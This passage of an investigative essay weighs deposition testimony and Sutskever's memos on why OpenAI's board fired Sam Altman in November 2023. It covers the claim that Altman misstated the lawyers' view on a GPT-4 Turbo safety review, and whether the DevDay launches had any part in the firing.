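| Toner's paper leads to a dispute about her seat | October 2023 | Before |
| Altman tells Murati that GPT-4 Turbo needs no safety review | 2023, day unknown | Probably before |
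| Sutskever sends his memos | Autumn 2023, day unknown | Unknown |
| Four directors sign the document dismissing Altman | 16 November 2023 | After |

Sutskever's deposition on 1 October 2025 gives the earliest date for when he began considering Altman's removal. Asked how long he had been considering it, he answered "at least a year". He would not call it planning, because it had not been feasible. He had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he said happened after a run of departures. Those directors left months before DevDay. Sutskever was recalling events from two years earlier, but the admission made him look as if he had waited a long time for his chance. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little reason to exaggerate a case against its chief executive.

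Sutskever's first known approach to Toner came in late September 2023, according to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of people for a book about Altman. In the passage quoted by lennxa in *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI*, Sutskever emailed Toner to ask if she could talk the next day, which was odd because they hardly spoke outside board meetings. On the phone he hesitated for some time before telling her, "You should talk to Mira more." Over the next few weeks he and Murati spoke to each of the outside directors. This fits Toner's recollection that two executives brought their complaints to the board in October.

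When Sutskever called Toner, he advised her to ask Murati, whose known complaints were about how Altman ran the company. He could still have had the coming launches in mind, since OpenAI had already announced the conference.

Sutskever also had a personal grievance. In October Altman promoted another researcher to Sutskever's level, which Sutskever took as a slight, according to the New York Times report carried by the Star-Advertiser. Two people told the Times that he had warned several directors he might quit, which they understood as a demand to choose between him and Altman. His lawyer called the claim that he threatened to quit "categorically false". In the memo on Altman, Sutskever complained that Altman had pitted the researcher Jakub Pachocki against him, and he testified that Altman had lied by telling the two men conflicting things about how the company would be run. Resentment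 may well have hardened Sutskever's position, but the promotion came after the call to Toner, and by his own account he had already been thinking about removing Altman for most of a year.

### The dispute over Toner's paper

Toner's paper, "Decoding Intentions: Artificial Intelligence and Costly Signals", came out in October. Altman told her it had harmed OpenAI. She told the board she wished she had phrased parts of it better, and explained that she had been writing for academics.

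Sutskever did not side with Toner at first. He testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, that he and Altman had discussed asking her to leave, and that he had supported the idea at least at one point. So the four people who later voted together were not yet united, even though Sutskever had already gone to Toner with hints about Altman.

The damage came from Altman falsely telling Sutskever, while this was going on, that McCauley wanted Toner removed. *OpenAI #12*, by thezvi, notes this in a summary of Hagey's reporting. According to Hagey, the outside directors caught the false claim only because they were in daily contact. Nonprofit directors do not normally talk every day, which suggests that by then they were already treating Altman as a serious problem.

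According to The Decoder, Altman has described his approach to the directors as "ham-fisted" but not manipulative, and he regarded the discussions as "very normal and healthy boardroom debate". That could be true of his wish to remove Toner, since Sutskever had some sympathy with it, but it doesn't explain why Altman attributed the wish to McCauley.

### What the Sutskever memos were

The outside directors asked for the memos. Sutskever testified that he had discussed his concerns with them and that one, most likely D'Angelo, then asked if he had screenshots. With help from colleagues, he compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, some photographed with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. He wrote a 52-page memo on Altman and another on Brockman, and sent both to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley as disappearing messages. He kept the memos from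 Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

On the first page of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. When Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever replied "Termination". He had given the directors his opinion of Altman before he sent the memo, so the memos added evidence to a case the directors were already considering.

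Sutskever could not remember when D'Angelo had asked for the screenshots, and people who have described Sutskever's memos date them only to the autumn of 2023. The memos could have arrived before DevDay or in the ten days after it. If they arrived after it, they would be a more likely trigger for the firing than the conference, because they dealt directly with whether Altman should keep his job.

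Other things happened in those ten days too. Two days before the firing, OpenAI executives in a Slack channel that included Sutskever discussed how to distance the company from effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The fact that an event happened shortly before the vote doesn't show that it influenced a director.

Sutskever agreed with WilmerHale that the process had been rushed. Asked why, he said the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He did not mention pressure from a product launch, although this was an obvious moment to raise it if he had felt any.

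### What Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo

GPT-4 Turbo, the model OpenAI launched at DevDay, is the one documented connection between the conference and the case against Altman. It appears on about the fourth page of Sutskever's memo, in a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and the DSB is the deployment safety board.

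According to the memo, Altman told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo did not need safety approval, and cited Kwon. When Murati asked Kwon on Slack, he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression".

Murati gave much the same account under oath, though the press reports of her testimony do not name the model. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that she said there was "misalignment" between the two men's versions and that she had confirmed they were "not the same thing". Harrison Dupré reported that she answered "Not always" when the lawyers asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023.

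Kwon's message is fairly strong evidence that Altman's statement was false. Kwon wrote it at the time, before anyone had sued, and had no obvious reason to contradict his chief executive unless he believed what he wrote. The message is weaker evidence that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood Kwon, or taken a vague remark as permission because it suited him, and Kwon would have been just as confused. A representative of OpenAI, where Kwon is still an executive, has said the matter was "not a big deal".

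Altman's public answers have been more general. In court he said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Peters noted that when The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he said that was "a better question for them". Neither answer addresses what he told Murati.

### Did GPT-4 Turbo skip its safety review?

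The claim that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without review is a separate accusation, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Murati testified that, to be safe, she made sure the model went through the deployment safety board. She now runs a competitor to OpenAI and was criticising Altman in that testimony, so she had no reason to invent a detail that helps the company.

It is easy to confuse the accusation that Altman misreported the lawyers' position with the accusation that the model skipped the panel. When the Wall Street Journal first reported the exchange in 2025, Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* relayed only the first. But thezvi believed the model had actually skipped the panel, and called that decision "not crazy" while condemning the lie about the lawyers. According to Murati's testimony, nobody decided to skip the panel.

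Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel. At the time, he had believed he knew "through secondhand knowledge" whether Altman supported or opposed a review. All the screenshots in that section of the memo came from Murati, and he never spoke to Kwon. Much else in the memo was also secondhand. In it, he suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so.

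This is a serious weakness in the memo as evidence of what Altman did, but it matters less for explaining the vote, because directors act on what they believe. Someone who read the memo without checking it could easily have thought that Altman had tried to get a model past the safety panel by misquoting a lawyer, and might not have known that Murati had stopped it.

### When did the exchange take place, and when did the directors hear of it?

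Nobody has published a date for Altman's remark. Reporters who reviewed the memos place it in 2023, while OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo. Paying developers could use a preview starting on the afternoon of 6 November, so he probably made the remark before DevDay. He could have made it slightly later if he was referring to the stable version, which had not yet been released.

In McCauley's deposition, which Heath quoted, a lawyer asked whether Altman's misrepresentation about GPT-4 Turbo was one of the incidents behind the decision to fire him. She answered yes, "we saw screenshots to that effect", so the directors knew about it by the time they voted. They may have seen the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, or earlier, among the documents that Toner said executives sent in October. In either case, they learned of it between the first conversations in late September and 16 November.

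If a director first read Kwon's message a few days after watching Altman present the model on stage, when customers were already using it, the misstatement might have looked more alarming than it would have in October. DevDay could have mattered in this way even if nobody objected to custom chatbots or a store. The conference date may also have made Altman impatient with the review. Karen Hao reported, according to Slashdot's summary, that he seemed to be getting round safety processes "for expediency", which may refer to the same episode. But no witness has described either sequence, and Murati, who was closest to the exchange, presented it as an example of how Altman made her job harder.

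GPT-4 Turbo was also only one item on a list. McCauley agreed that five other matters had contributed:

- Altman's foot-dragging over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- His assurance that the safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
- His failure to disclose the unreviewed test in India.
- His failure to tell the board before releasing ChatGPT.
- His false report of what McCauley had said about Toner.

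The lawyer drew up this list and McCauley agreed with each item, so it may not be complete or in her order of importance. But four of the five had happened or begun well before the autumn of 2023, and the dispute about Toner dates from October. Most of the directors' case would remain without the GPT-4 Turbo item.

### Do DevDay, the GPTs or the GPT Store appear in the evidence?

DevDay, the GPTs and the GPT Store do not come up in the extracts Heath published from Toner's and McCauley's depositions, in Peters's report of Murati's testimony, or in the pages of Sutskever's transcript that cover his sending of the memos and OpenAI's questions about them. One complaint in the memos was that Altman had told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream, but the published description does not connect it with DevDay.

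The court unsealed only parts of the depositions, so a mention of the launches could still turn up. Lawyers also choose what to ask, and neither side had much to gain by asking about the GPT Store. But these witnesses discussed small grievances at length, and the three outside directors had asked Sutskever for all the material he had. If the launches had alarmed them, the subject would probably have come up at least in passing.

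Toner's account of a quarrel over Poe, the chatbot platform run by D'Angelo's company, is the testimony most closely related to the GPT Store. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. Toner was surprised because the directors had agreed that a conflict would be unacceptable only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and Poe used other companies' models. Brockman then gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing confusion inside OpenAI. Altman promised to talk to D'Angelo about it. Toner later learned that Altman had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a competitor.

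Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had started to supervise them more actively. She is not a neutral witness, and Altman may have been sincerely worried about Poe. But if she is right about the emails, D'Angelo had a reason to distrust Altman seven months before DevDay, and it concerned D'Angelo's own seat on the board.

### Evidence of a wider worry about commercial priorities

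The documents contain complaints that OpenAI put products first, and some of these complaints reached the directors. After GPT-4's release, Jan Leike wrote to directors that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission" and that safety came third, behind products and research. McCauley wrote to her fellow directors that the board should be "increasing its level of scrutiny".

Leike soon had a more concrete grievance. That summer OpenAI promised a fifth of its secured computing power to a new team, led by Leike and Sutskever, that would work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later said it received one to two per cent. Researchers believed OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing because the promise had never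 been realistic. This probably affected Sutskever's opinion of how OpenAI was run, though he did not list it among his reasons in the published testimony.

The argument over new directors also had a commercial side. Toner testified that others wanted to add an expert in AI safety while Altman generally proposed people with "more of a commercial startup background", and that he contributed significantly to the resulting deadlock. This is probably the best evidence that the directors' case had something to do with commerce, because McCauley confirmed that the failure to add a safety expert had made their concerns worse. But the disagreement was over who would supervise Altman, and it began months before he announced the GPT Store.

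Murati had complained about speed even earlier, in her September 2022 list, quoted in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). She described OpenAI's approach as "do-everything and do it fast" and wrote that the top goal was $100 million in revenue and that, in Altman's view, it "didn't matter how we got to this number". She was mostly objecting to constant changes of priority and to learning of Altman's concerns from other people, although the quoted remarks alone resemble the quarrel over commercialisation that journalists described after the firing. She proposed that Altman get better information and use official channels.

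Murati's opinion matters especially because she supplied much of the evidence. Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors were "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam". In the deposition played to the jury, Murati stood by her criticisms from 2022 and said that her concerns had been "completely management related".
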